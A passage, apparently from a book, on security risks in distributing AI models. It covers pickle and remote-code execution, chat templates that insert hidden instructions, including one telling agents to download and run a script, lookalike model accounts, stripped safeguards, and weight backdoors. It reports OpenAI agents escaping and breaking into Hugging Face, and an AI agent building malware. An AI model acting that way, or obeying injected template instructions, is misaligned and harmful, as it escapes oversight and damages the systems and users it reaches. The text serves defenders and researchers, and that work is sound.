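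Heartbleed shows how this can work. Metasploit, a widely used collection of tools for testing and attacking systems, gained a module that detected vulnerable servers. Criminals could use it to look for victims, but administrators could also use it to find and repair their own companies' servers. The module was useless against repaired servers. However, administrators had to act quickly. Schneier reports that hackers began to exploit the flaw within minutes of the announcement, and more than 300,000 public web servers were still vulnerable in late June, over two months later.

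An open-weight model can help defenders in the same way. A company can have GLM-5.3 attack a copy of its network, then fix the flaws the model finds. But the Metasploit module looked for one known flaw and lost its value as people fixed it, whereas a general model can go on to look for others.

A capable model also supplies some of the skill an attacker would otherwise need. CyberScoop's coverage of the letter cites security experts who warn that low-level criminals would be among those who benefit most from widely available AI tools, because they have so far lacked the expertise or resources for serious attacks.

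CISA's point that attackers will get the tools anyway is weaker for models too. A competent criminal can write a program that scans for one flaw, but very few could train a model like GLM-5.2. The point is strong again once another laboratory has published an equally capable model, as with Alder and Birch.

The precedent is least helpful in biology. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raised this objection in Anthropic's 27 July response to the letter. He opposed a ban on open-weight models, called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed with much of the letter. But he rejected the idea that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp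 Speed, the US programme to speed up covid-19 vaccines, as an example of such a defence.

The signatories wrote that defenders need comparable models and that openness broadens what defenders can do. This is not quite the claim that Amodei rejected, and it could be true even if attackers gained more. But openness makes people safer overall only if defenders gain more than attackers. The history of security tools gives some reason to expect this for software that its owners can repair quickly, and almost none for a disease.

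Amodei wants developers to test all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed, instead of assuming an answer. Such tests can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but they are less suited to predicting how fast thousands of companies or hospitals will respond.

### Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2

Supporters of open weights gained a real example in July 2026, when Hugging Face was investigating a break-in by escaped OpenAI models. Closed models blocked the investigation, so the company turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the investigators had to submit large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers.

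Hugging Face used AI agents running GLM-5.2 on its own machines to go through a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents reconstructed the order of the attack, identified which passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimated that this took hours instead of the usual days. Because the company ran the model itself, the attack data and stolen credentials stayed on its systems.

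This case shows that a defender can urgently need a model that will handle attack material, and that an open-weight model can meet that need when hosted ones refuse. A single case is not enough to tell how often this happens, or whether such benefits outweigh the help that attackers get from the same models. Hugging Face is also unusually well equipped for a victim, and the insurance firm would probably have neither the hardware nor the staff to do the same.

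The case has little to do with the "many eyes" argument for open-source security. Hugging Face needed a model that no provider could block, and it would have benefited just as much if nobody outside Z.ai had examined GLM-5.2. It did not need to understand the model's weights or repair a fault in them.

The attack is also not evidence that open weights help criminals, because neither of the escaped models had public weights. The more capable one was an internal prototype, and according to OpenAI (2026), the company had been testing both with their refusals deliberately reduced. Keeping the weights private did not stop the models from attacking another company.

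OpenAI then admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for defenders who want to use its models for security work. Programmes like this could give defenders much of the same help without the release of any weights, provided defenders get approval before an attack begins. Hugging Face advised other defenders to check a capable model and have it ready to run on their own machines before they need it. It added that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

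## Model files that run code when loaded

A defender who follows Hugging Face's advice has to load a downloaded model, which is not always safe. Some model files, like the fraudster's "uncensored" copy, run hidden code when loaded. That code gives its author the same access to the machine as a poisoned package would. Of all the ways to tamper with a model, this is the closest to ordinary malware, and many of the defences are familiar too.

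### How a pickle file runs code

A model in memory consists of Python objects: arrays of numbers, the layers that use them, and settings. To save the model, a program must turn these objects into a sequence of bytes. The traditional tool for this is pickle, a module that comes with Python.

A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild saved objects. Some instructions fetch a function by name and others call it, because Python can rebuild some objects only by running the code that creates them. The function doesn't have to be related to the model, so an attacker can name one that runs commands on the computer, and Python will call it while loading the model.

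PyTorch has long used pickle for its checkpoints, so the danger spread with the models. In 2024, the software security company JFrog drew attention to it in *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, JFrog flagged about 100 models on the Hugging Face hub, 95% of them built with PyTorch. About a fifth opened a connection through which someone else could control the user's machine. JFrog thought other security researchers might have uploaded some of them.

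PyTorch can also read pickle files in a restricted mode. According to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025), this mode accepts only arrays of numbers and simple values, and will not import other code. PyTorch has used this mode by default since version 2.6, though users can switch it off.

The safetensors format, which Hugging Face developed, goes further by leaving out instructions altogether. A safetensors file holds the arrays of numbers and a header that lists each array's name, type, shape and position. The loading program copies the numbers into memory without running any code from the file.

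This works because the file leaves out the architecture, which must be supplied separately. A format that stores the whole model is more convenient, but it has to describe calculations as well as numbers, and some formats can describe harmful calculations. TensorFlow's main format allows this by design. Keras, another framework, describes the architecture in JSON, a text format programmers usually think of as plain data. It offers a "safe mode" for loading the architecture.

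Digregorio and colleagues examined model-loading tools advertised as both convenient and secure. They found six previously unknown flaws that let a model file run code of the attacker's choice, including the first officially catalogued flaws in Keras's safe mode. Even a data format is unsafe if the program that reads it is flawed, as with the malformed image that Xiao and colleagues used in 2017. Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed people who work with machine learning and found that labels such as "safe mode" made them more confident in the software than its security warranted.

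### Custom code beside safe weights

Hugging Face's transformers library already contains the code for common architectures, so a safetensors file and some settings are enough. A new architecture may need code that the library lacks. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer who invents a new way of encoding word order, for example, has to publish the Python code for it with the weights, or every user would have to write that code again.

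The transformers library runs a model uploader's Python files only if the user sets an option called trust_remote_code. It then downloads the files and runs them with all the access the user has. These files could steal passwords even if the weights are in a safe format.

Siddiq and colleagues analysed about 45,000 repositories containing custom code across five model hubs. That is a small share, since Hugging Face alone held about 2.1 million models, but it includes well-known ones such as DeepSeek-R1. The team also read more than 600 developer discussions and found persistent confusion about what running remote code involves. A user who learns from an error message that a model needs remote code enabled will probably just enable it.

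In June 2026, researchers at the security company Pluto disclosed a flaw in the transformers library that let a malicious model run its code even when the user had refused permission, as Underhill (2026) reports in *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution*. This was an ordinary software bug, and the remedy is to keep the library up to date.

On 24 November 2026, JFrog discovered an attack that tried several of these routes at once. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes how a new account published what looked like a fine-tune of Meta's Llama. The model contained custom Python code and two pickle files that would steal passwords and keys. It also had a malicious chat template (a small program that prepares a conversation for the model). JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded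 and tested the model, though nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

The code ran on the agent's own machine during a test, fourteen seconds after the upload. It sent what it found to a repository on Hugging Face, publishing the agent's access key and database password. Five hours later the same account uploaded a second model, which had custom code but no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine. Hugging Face showed no warning, but it disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

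Current defaults would have stopped the first model on most machines. The custom code needed the user's permission to run, PyTorch's restricted mode rejects the pickle files, and transformers confines chat templates to a sandbox, where they cannot reach the rest of the system. But the last two measures would not have protected a user who had given permission. Some model servers also process templates without a sandbox.

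### Instructions hidden in chat templates

A language model receives a conversation as one long text, with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. The chat template assembles this text before every reply, and often adds a standing instruction such as a request to be helpful. Templates are written in Jinja, a simple language with conditions and loops that web developers use to fill in pages. A GGUF file contains the template, while models in safetensors or PyTorch formats usually come with it in a separate file, so a safe format for the weights does not remove the danger from the template.

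Some malicious templates are designed to break out of the program that processes them and run commands on the machine. A sandbox blocks the known attacks. These attacks also fail in programs that process templates without Python, such as llama.cpp, a popular tool for running GGUF files.

A template can do harm without escaping a sandbox. Suppose the volunteer who made the insurance firm's GGUF file had written its template so that, whenever a letter mentions a certain repair shop, it inserts a line telling the model to describe the claim as well documented. The employee would see the letter and the summary but not the inserted line. The model would behave as if it had a backdoor, although every weight was authentic, and antivirus software would have no malicious program to detect.

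Pillar Security's *LLM backdoors at the inference level* described this attack in July 2025. It warned that an attacker can make a repository's web page show a clean template while the download contains a malicious one. Fogel and colleagues (2026) then tested malicious templates on 18 models and four programs for running them. Their tests included templates that stayed dormant until a trigger phrase appeared and templates that hijacked an agent's use of its tools.

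The same mechanism can protect a model. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* reports that a template that clearly marked the user's text as untrusted, together with a cautious standing instruction, improved refusal of jailbreaks by an average of 12.5% across seven models. The models did not get worse at harmless tasks.

Templates are also much easier to inspect than weights, since a programmer can read one and spot a suspicious condition. *Canary*, an audit of about 185,000 GGUF models, searched their templates automatically without running them and found 24 dangerous ones. Twenty could run commands in a vulnerable loading program. The other four only changed what the model said. One of these inserted a link into the conversation and told the model not to mention the hidden instructions. The word "test" in that model's name suggests its author may have been experimenting.

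### The Malspark scan of November 2026

Two campaigns discovered in late November were more serious. On 26 November the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports that five GGUF models from two accounts were malicious. They had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. The article's title equates downloads with victims, but one person may download a file several times, and many who download it may never be infected. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, gives a later total of 2,807 downloads.

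One account, Mir2k, uploaded two "uncensored" models as GGUF files with a Windows program attached after the weights. The program could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and watch through the webcam. Software that runs GGUF files doesn't read past the weights, so the models worked normally. The safetensors format would have prevented this, because its loader rejects a file that contains anything beyond the arrays listed in the header.

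At first, nothing would have started the hidden program. On 26 November, two to four days after the uploads, the account replaced both templates. The new ones told the model to begin every answer with a command that would unpack and start the program if the user ran it. Unlike a malicious pickle file, which can run code when loaded, these models therefore relied on the user to run the command.

The other account, timdedid, targeted AI agents. When a user's message contained a common phrase, the account's template inserted a false system instruction telling the agent to download and run a script. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the attack worked only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Malspark could not obtain the script, so its purpose is unknown.

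Hugging Face disabled all five models. But on 29 November, KIberblick found an identical copy of one of timdedid's files on Ollama, another model distribution service, where the page showed 173 downloads.

Malspark's count of five should be treated as a minimum, because Malspark searched one hub on one day, after Hugging Face had already removed the models from JFrog's case. A scan of templates and leftover bytes also cannot find harmful behaviour hidden in the weights. *Canary*'s higher count does not contradict Malspark's, because *Canary* counted every dangerous template, whether or not the template's author was attacking anyone.

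Earlier searches for other kinds of attack found malicious models at much higher rates than Malspark's result of one repository in about 650,000. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) mentions one that found 91 among about 760,000, or one in about 8,400, and another that found 14 among 12,793, or one in about 900. The three searches used different methods on different collections, so their rates don't show a trend.

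### Why most alarms would be false

Malicious models seem to be rare on any of these counts, which makes them hard to find reliably. Faisal reports that 226,310 of the repositories in Malspark's scan contained GGUF models. Suppose a hub checks them all with a scanner that catches every malicious model and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. If five are malicious, the results are:

- true alarms: 5
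- false alarms: 226,305 × 0.001 ≈ 226
- share of alarms that are true: 5 ÷ 231 ≈ 2%

The scanner correctly clears 99.9% of harmless models, but about 98% of its alarms are false. Even if Malspark missed most of the malicious models and there were actually 50, only about 18% of the alarms would be correct.

The hub can manage this problem, since a small team could examine 231 models and remove the bad ones. It is worse for users who see the raw warnings, because they will soon learn that most are false alarms. They can judge a warning better by considering where the file came from. All five models in Malspark's scan were advertised as uncensored, and neither account belonged to an established developer. A warning about such a file deserves more attention than the same warning about a well-known laboratory's official release.

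Real scanners also miss attacks. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the live Malspark files. Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under two gigabytes, according to KIberblick. One of the Mir2k models had nine billion parameters, which would take up more than two gigabytes even at two bits per parameter.

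Most pickle scanners read the instructions in a file without running them and compare the functions it imports with a list of forbidden or permitted ones. No list of forbidden functions is complete, because many Python packages contain functions that can run code. Other scanners load the file in isolation and monitor what it does. These need more computing power and can miss code that does nothing harmful during the test. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes two malicious models that the hub's checks failed to flag, apparently because one of the scanners did not recognise the file as a pickle.

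Pradhan and colleagues designed three new pickle attacks and tested them on ten scanners and four model hubs. Their most successful attack evaded the scanners 63% of the time. It also got past PyTorch's restricted mode, which they believe no earlier attack had done. The attacks were built to defeat scanners, so the evasion rate for ordinary malware should be lower, and the team proposed fixes that improved detection. Still, a clean scan is weak evidence that a file from a skilled attacker is safe.

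### Flagged models in public code

Even an accurate warning helps only if someone acts on it. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database had flagged. They found 3,757 of the models, about 22%, in at least one project. The names appeared in 21,313 places across 5,040 repositories.

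A flag means that a scanner found something unsafe in a model's files, such as a pickle file that could run code. It does not establish that anyone meant harm, and a mention in a project's code does not prove that anyone loads the model. These figures therefore do not mean that thousands of projects use malware. The flagged model that appears most often, with 976 mentions, is one that Hugging Face made for testing software. The list also includes YOLO11, an image-detection model from Ultralytics that other people have used as the base for 100 fine-tunes.

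To see how developers use flagged models, Nguyen and colleagues analysed 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, excluding test files. They traced where each model's name went in the program and looked for recurring patterns. The code often passed the name straight to a function that downloaded or loaded the model. Some developers had also set trust_remote_code. None of the patterns included checking the model's provenance or making the file safe.

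The method identifies common patterns, so it could miss a few careful developers. A company might also check models before they reach the program, for instance by keeping approved copies on its own server. But if checks inside the code were widespread, they should have appeared among the patterns. Developers seem to leave security to the loading library, so its default settings are very important.

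### Defences that carry over from packages

The insurance firm can protect itself from malicious loading code much as it would from a poisoned package. The simplest measure is to use safetensors or GGUF files instead of pickle files. If a model exists only as a pickle file, someone can convert it on an isolated machine with no data for hidden code to steal.

Safe defaults, such as PyTorch's restricted mode, protect even people who have never heard of pickle. Microsoft took a similar step in 2022, when it began to block macros (small programs inside Office documents) in files from the internet. Users could still turn macros on, but a single click was no longer enough to run them. The firm should keep restricted mode on, keep its libraries up to date and refuse custom code unless a programmer has read it.

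Isolation limits the damage when these measures fail. The firm can load models on a machine that holds no passwords and has little or no internet access. In the JFrog case, the malicious code sent stolen data to Hugging Face, the same site from which a firm would download its models, so a rule that allowed all traffic to Hugging Face would have let the stolen data out. ThreatRoundup recommends letting such machines download from the site but not upload to it.

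Scanning is still worth doing because it takes little effort and catches careless attackers. The firm should scan the exact version it will use and keep to that version. Mir2k's templates were harmless when first uploaded, so someone who checked them only then and later updated the model would have received the dangerous ones. A signature that covers the template as well as the weights could reveal such a change.

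Isolation and virus scans will not stop a template from making the model praise a fraudulent claim. To prevent that, the employee can ask a programmer to read the template inside the downloaded file, or replace it with the one from the laboratory's original release.

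## Model hubs as package registries

The insurance firm can inspect the file it downloads, but it relies on the hub to show who published it. Anyone who controls the volunteer's account, or a similar-looking one, can offer the employee a different file. Package registries have dealt with this problem for years. In July 2024 CISA advised platforms that distribute models to work towards the security measures expected of registries, and to consider what might be different for AI.

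Those measures come from *Principles for Package Repository Security* (Cable and Steindler, 2024), a framework that CISA promoted and OpenSSF published. It ranks registries from level 0 (very little security) to level 3 (an aspiration for many smaller registries). The levels are voluntary, as CISA (2024) noted when it announced them. Five months later, CISA named five major registries, including npm and PyPI but no model hubs, that were taking steps in line with the framework.

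### Accounts, permissions, files and client tools

The framework starts with accounts. At level 1, a registry supports a second login factor, such as a code from an authenticator app. At level 2, it requires one from the maintainers of critical packages, for example the 1% with the most downloads, and at level 3 from every maintainer. Since January 2024, PyPI has required a second factor from everyone who publishes, while Hugging Face introduced it as an option. Someone who stole a well-known lab's account could replace a model that thousands of people trust, so the rule for the top 1% would suit a hub well.

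Authorisation limits what a person or program can do after logging in. A level 1 registry offers access keys that work only for chosen packages, and a level 3 registry issues short-lived keys for each release. Hugging Face offers separate roles within an organisation and tokens restricted to particular repositories. Short-lived keys help because people forget to cancel old ones. The key that let an attacker into LiteLLM's systems in October 2026 had leaked in May.

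Level 1 of the general measures includes a way to report security flaws and some defence against confusable names. Level 2 adds malware scanning and a rule against replacing published versions, and level 3 adds a public log of events and machine-readable warnings about malicious packages. Hugging Face accepts security reports by email and scans uploads. It also puts the account name in every model's address, which Cable and Steindler count as a defence against confusable names.

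The last group of measures concerns the program that downloads the files. At level 1, it can install an exact version, which Hugging Face's libraries allow. At level 3, it can repair known flaws by upgrading to a corrected version. This works much less well for models because a corrected package normally does the same job as the old one, while a newer model may write different summaries, so the insurance firm would have to test it before relying on it.

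A hub could have every login protection on this list and still distribute malicious models, because attackers can simply open accounts of their own.

### Lookalike models

*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the AI security company HiddenLayer, describes a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter that the company found on 7 May. An account called Open-OSS had reproduced OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's real documentation. The main difference was an instruction to run a script, which installed a password stealer on Windows machines.

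The fake reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer thinks these numbers were almost certainly inflated. The names of 657 accounts that liked the model followed one of two automatic patterns. Hugging Face removed the fake after HiddenLayer reported it.

The address correctly showed that the model came from Open-OSS. But this helps only people who know which account belongs to OpenAI, and "Open-OSS" sounds plausible. People who are unsure may look at popularity instead, which an attacker can easily fake. A hub could compare new model cards with those of well-known models and hold back near copies from unknown accounts. Someone would have to review the matches, because legitimate fine-tunes and quantized copies also reuse the original's description.

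A larger campaign began in September 2026. The security company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts, most of them posing as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2, according to the Russian news report *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* ("They wanted to run Qwen2 but ran a crypto farm. Mass substitution discovered on Hugging Face"; Antipov, 2026). The attacker targeted servers with graphics processors, which can mine cryptocurrency as well as run models. The most popular fake contained no model. If the user had allowed custom code to run, it installed a mining program disguised as part of the operating system. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access.

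That fake had 28,412 downloads by 28 October. Hugging Face's scanners, from the companies Protect AI and JFrog, looked for known malware and dangerous file formats and did not recognise the harmful Python code. The number of infected servers is unknown. Pluto estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received only about $5,000. Pluto also saw nine machines, probably in one cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed.

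### Abandoned account names

An attacker can also take over a name that people already trust. On Hugging Face, programs download a model using its address, which consists of the account name and the model name. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, found that when someone deleted an account, its name became available again.

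Suppose the volunteer who made the insurance firm's file deletes his account. A program that tries to download the model will fail, and somebody will probably investigate. A stranger can then register the old account name and upload a malicious model at the same address, and the program will start working again.

The danger is harder to notice if the volunteer first transfers his models to a new account. Hugging Face forwards requests from the old address to the new one, so every program keeps working and nobody has a reason to update the address. If he then deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name, the forwarding stops and the same programs download the stranger's model.

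Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offered Hugging Face models whose authors had deleted their accounts. The researchers registered some of the abandoned names, uploaded models containing code that connected back to them, and gained access to the environments where the services ran those models. On Google's service, the environment was a container with limited access to the rest of the system. The researchers later removed the code. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models at addresses others could reuse.

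The researchers told Google about the problem in February 2025. Google now checks daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks customers from deploying them. This protects Google's customers but not people who download directly from the hub. In September 2025 Saraf and Balassiano wrote that the underlying risk remained.

At level 2, a package registry must stop anyone from reusing a deleted package's name and version together, but this rule would not fully solve the problem, because an attacker could reuse the name with a new version number. The rule offers some protection to people who install a fixed version, but most programs that load models just download the latest files at an address. A hub would need a stricter rule that permanently retires an account name once other people have downloaded its models. A few newcomers would have to choose another name, which seems a minor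 inconvenience.

### What a fixed revision can and cannot prevent

Users can pin a model to an exact revision without waiting for the hub to change its rules. Each model on Hugging Face is a Git repository, so the site stores it with a history of changes. Every saved state has an identifier calculated from its contents and history, which a programmer can use to request that revision.

If a stranger takes over an abandoned address and uploads a different model, a program pinned to the old revision gets an error instead of the malicious file. Pinning also protects against a malicious version uploaded through a stolen account. The programmer has to pin the identifier of one saved state, because a label such as "main" moves to the newest version with each upload. A model's settings can also refer to custom code in another repository, which the programmer has to pin separately.

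Pinning cannot correct a bad first choice. A server owner who pinned the fake Qwen2 would have received the same mining program every time. Pinning also gives only partial protection against a file that is dangerous but dormant. Someone who pinned the first revision of the Mir2k models that Düzgün described would have avoided the later instructions for starting the hidden program, but the program would still have been on their disk.

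An identifier is also useless if the author deletes the repository. For important systems, Saraf and Balassiano recommend scanning the model and then keeping a copy in trusted storage. The insurance firm already has such a copy, so it won't be affected if the volunteer's account disappears. The risk returns when the employee sets up a second machine and downloads the model again by name.

### Files that the hub processes

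A registry can store a package without running it, but model hubs often process what strangers upload, for example by converting a model to another format or preparing a dataset for display. If that processing runs code from the upload, an attacker may gain access to the hub's systems.

Hugging Face offered a service that converted PyTorch's pickle files to the safer safetensors format. Anyone could enter the address of a public model, and an official bot would propose the converted file to the model's owner. HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* showed in 2024 that the service ran any code inside the pickle files it loaded, so an attacker could take over the service by submitting a malicious model.

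An attacker could have stolen the bot's access token and used it to propose changes to any repository on the site. HiddenLayer also showed, on a copy of the service, that malicious code could persist and alter models that other people submitted later. The company stopped before taking the real token and warned Hugging Face before publishing.

Owners had good reason to accept the bot's proposals, since it belonged to the hub and offered a security improvement, and they had no practical way to review a file of weights by eye. The bot had made 42,657 contributions, some of which Google and Microsoft had accepted. One of the Google models had been downloaded more than 3.8 million times in a month. HiddenLayer found no sign of tampering in that model and did not show that anyone had previously attacked the service. As with Thompson's compiler, the weakness was that people trusted a translator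 whose output they could not read.

### The July 2026 intrusion

OpenAI's AI agents caused the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026. It also began in a system that processed uploads, in this case datasets. The agents reached several internal clusters and accessed some internal datasets and credentials that Hugging Face's services used.

People who download models urgently needed to know whether the intruder had altered any. On 16 July, Hugging Face said it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces, which are small applications hosted on the site. It was more definite about its own container images and published packages, which it said it had "verified clean".

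The difference in wording matters because a company can check its own software against its source code and build records, but it has no similar record of what millions of other people's models should contain. It can look for stored files that changed without a matching upload, but an upload made with a stolen token may look like an ordinary update. Hugging Face did not explain how it checked the models, so outsiders cannot judge how likely it was to notice a small change.

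Popular models have some independent protection because thousands of people hold copies from before the intrusion. Any of them can check whether the file on the hub has changed by comparing its digital fingerprint, a short value calculated from the file's contents, with that of their own copy. An intruder who altered a famous model would therefore run a high risk of discovery. Far fewer people could notice a change to a model with 20 downloads, like many volunteers' conversions.

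The announcement also came within days of the discovery, before Hugging Face had finished assessing whether the intruder had reached customer or partner data. The company had closed the flaws that let the intruder in, rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled the exposed credentials. It advised all users to replace their access tokens as a precaution and hired outside investigators. The company's finding is reassuring but does not prove that every public model was intact.

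### Models whose safeguards someone has removed

Few people would dispute that a hub should remove a fake that steals passwords, but it is harder to decide what to do with an authentic model whose uploader accurately says that it no longer refuses harmful requests. The framework for package registries does not cover this decision. Registries sometimes host tools that intruders also use, such as Impacket on PyPI, but on model hubs, models with their safeguards removed are a whole category of uploads.

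In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models that could* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article on the news site Transformer. Abliteration disables the small part of a model that determines whether it refuses a request.

Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Several of the same developer's other models stayed on the site, including another GLM-5.3 without safeguards, which users could download after accepting conditions. Other developers' models advertised for offensive uses also stayed up. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed only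 that one.

This may be because the policy depends on what a model is designed for. Abliteration changes a model in much the same way whether it is meant for novelists or criminals, so moderators have little to judge by except the name and description. An uploader can evade the rule by choosing a blander name. The rule may still make these models harder for beginners to find, but it hardly limits what people can do with them.

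Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that the tool merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Security testers and novelists may want such a model too, so wanting one doesn't show what a person intends to do with it. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but points out that this is different from offering the result to everyone.

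Woodward's distinction concerns marginal risk. The House committees put the cost of removing most of GLM-5.3's refusals at about $4,400. Downloading an already modified copy from a hub saves that money, which matters little to a well-funded group, but a teenager with no money or training might never have been able to modify the model. The hub also pays for storing and delivering very large files. It therefore helps the least capable attackers most, though many of them will lack the hardware to run the largest models.

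A rule based on ability would follow this reasoning better than one based on advertising. The hub could allow stripped copies of weaker models and restrict those made from models that had shown a serious ability to attack computer systems. Stokel-Walker cites Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. Government test results could provide similar evidence for other models. The hub could require a verified identity for access to the restricted copies, which would preserve some access for security testers. It would have to choose a threshold and update it as models improved. Uploaders might also hide which model they had started from.

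### Removing a model when copies remain

A takedown leaves existing copies in place and stops new downloads from only one address. The hub may be unable to warn people who already have the file, because it lets them download most public models without an account. After Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope removed the first accounts behind the fake Qwen2 models, 19 new repositories appeared within days. When Antipov reported the campaign at the end of October, Hugging Face had blocked the main fake, but a copy from another account was still available.

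Hubs could find exact copies by sharing digital fingerprints. KIberblick recognised timdedid's file on Ollama by comparing its fingerprint with the one Düzgün had published, without downloading the model. The method fails if the uploader changes a single byte, but a shared list of fingerprints would still catch careless copying. Hubs could distribute the list through the machine-readable warnings that Cable and Steindler place at level 3.

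Removing a model whose safeguards have been stripped achieves less than removing malware, because people who want the model will look for a mirror. They may even learn what to search for from news of the removal. Deleting the model still makes it somewhat less convenient to get, especially if the file is too large for most people to host.

### Reliance on one hub

Hugging Face has about 18 million users. Other hubs exist, such as ModelScope and OpenCSG, but several large catalogues that look like alternatives also draw on Hugging Face. Saraf and Balassiano found reusable model addresses on Google's Kaggle and in the Google and Microsoft cloud services. A customer may therefore receive a malicious model from Hugging Face without visiting the site.

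Concentration also has security advantages. Düzgün could search more than three million repositories because they were all in one place, and a single takedown can stop most new downloads of a malicious file. But an intrusion at the main hub could affect far more people than one at a smaller hub, and the owner's decisions about which models to allow affect most of the field.

Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, but the deal has not closed. On 4 December 2026, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the companies still expected to complete it in the first half of 2027 if regulators approved. The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026).

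Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that the deal would spread power instead of concentrating it. In Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal*, he says that companies selling access to closed models now hold much of the power, and that a stronger open platform would compete with them. Even if he is right about the market for models, the market for distributing them could stay just as concentrated.

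Under the plan, Hugging Face would remain independent and would not favour Nvidia's chips over competitors' products. That promise addresses the most obvious commercial worry, but it does not settle who would have the final say over models without safeguards, which need chips like Nvidia's to run.

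## Checkpoints with hidden behaviour

The insurance firm's model could have been trained to describe every claim from one repair shop as well documented, even if the file uses a safe format, its chat template is clean, the account really belongs to the volunteer, and no scanner has found malicious code. The harm would then come from the weights, a legitimate part of the file that the model cannot run without. Ordinary software has no close precedent for this. Even Thompson's altered compiler contained instructions that an expert could in principle have found by taking the compiled program apart.

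### Sabotage and accident

Several kinds of fault in the weights could produce a misleading summary. One is a backdoor triggered by the name of the repair shop. Another is a targeted false belief, which needs no trigger. If someone has altered what the model learned about one type of policy, it will get that policy wrong whenever the subject comes up. A general weakness, such as a tendency to obey instructions hidden in letters, affects many inputs, and any outsider can exploit it. The fault could also be an accidental bias, such as treating letters in poor English as less credible because of patterns in the training text.

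A backdoor or a targeted false belief usually, but not always, suggests that someone meant harm. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), "benign failures" can also make a model behave as if it had a backdoor. Some developers deliberately plant a harmless trigger as a fingerprint to recognise copies of their own model. Conversely, a careful attacker could plant a fault that looks like an accidental bias.

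The behaviour itself offers some clues. A nonsense phrase is unlikely to transform a model's answers by chance, and a change that benefits one repair shop is more suspicious than one that hurts a broad group of claimants. The model's history is better evidence. If the laboratory's original treats the repair shop normally and the university's fine-tune praises it, fine-tuning introduced the fault. If the fine-tuning data also contains several hundred letters praising the shop, they are fairly clearly the cause. Even so, the university may have collected them in good faith from someone else. As with DeepSeek's models, proof of intent would have to come from outside the model, for instance from access logs or messages.

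### A sticker on a stop sign

Researchers were describing this as a supply-chain problem by 2017. *BadNets: Identifying Vulnerabilities in the Machine Learning Model Supply Chain* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a user who pays someone else to train a neural network or downloads a finished one. The user tests the network on his own pictures and accepts it if it does well.

The team worked with a network that found American road signs in photographs and sorted them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They added training pictures in which a stop sign carried a small sticker, and labelled those signs as speed limits. They trained a separate network for each of three stickers, all about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. The networks misread between 90% and 94% of stop signs that had the sticker. On signs without one,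 their average accuracy was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for an honestly trained network, so the user's check would probably not have revealed the problem. The researchers also put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

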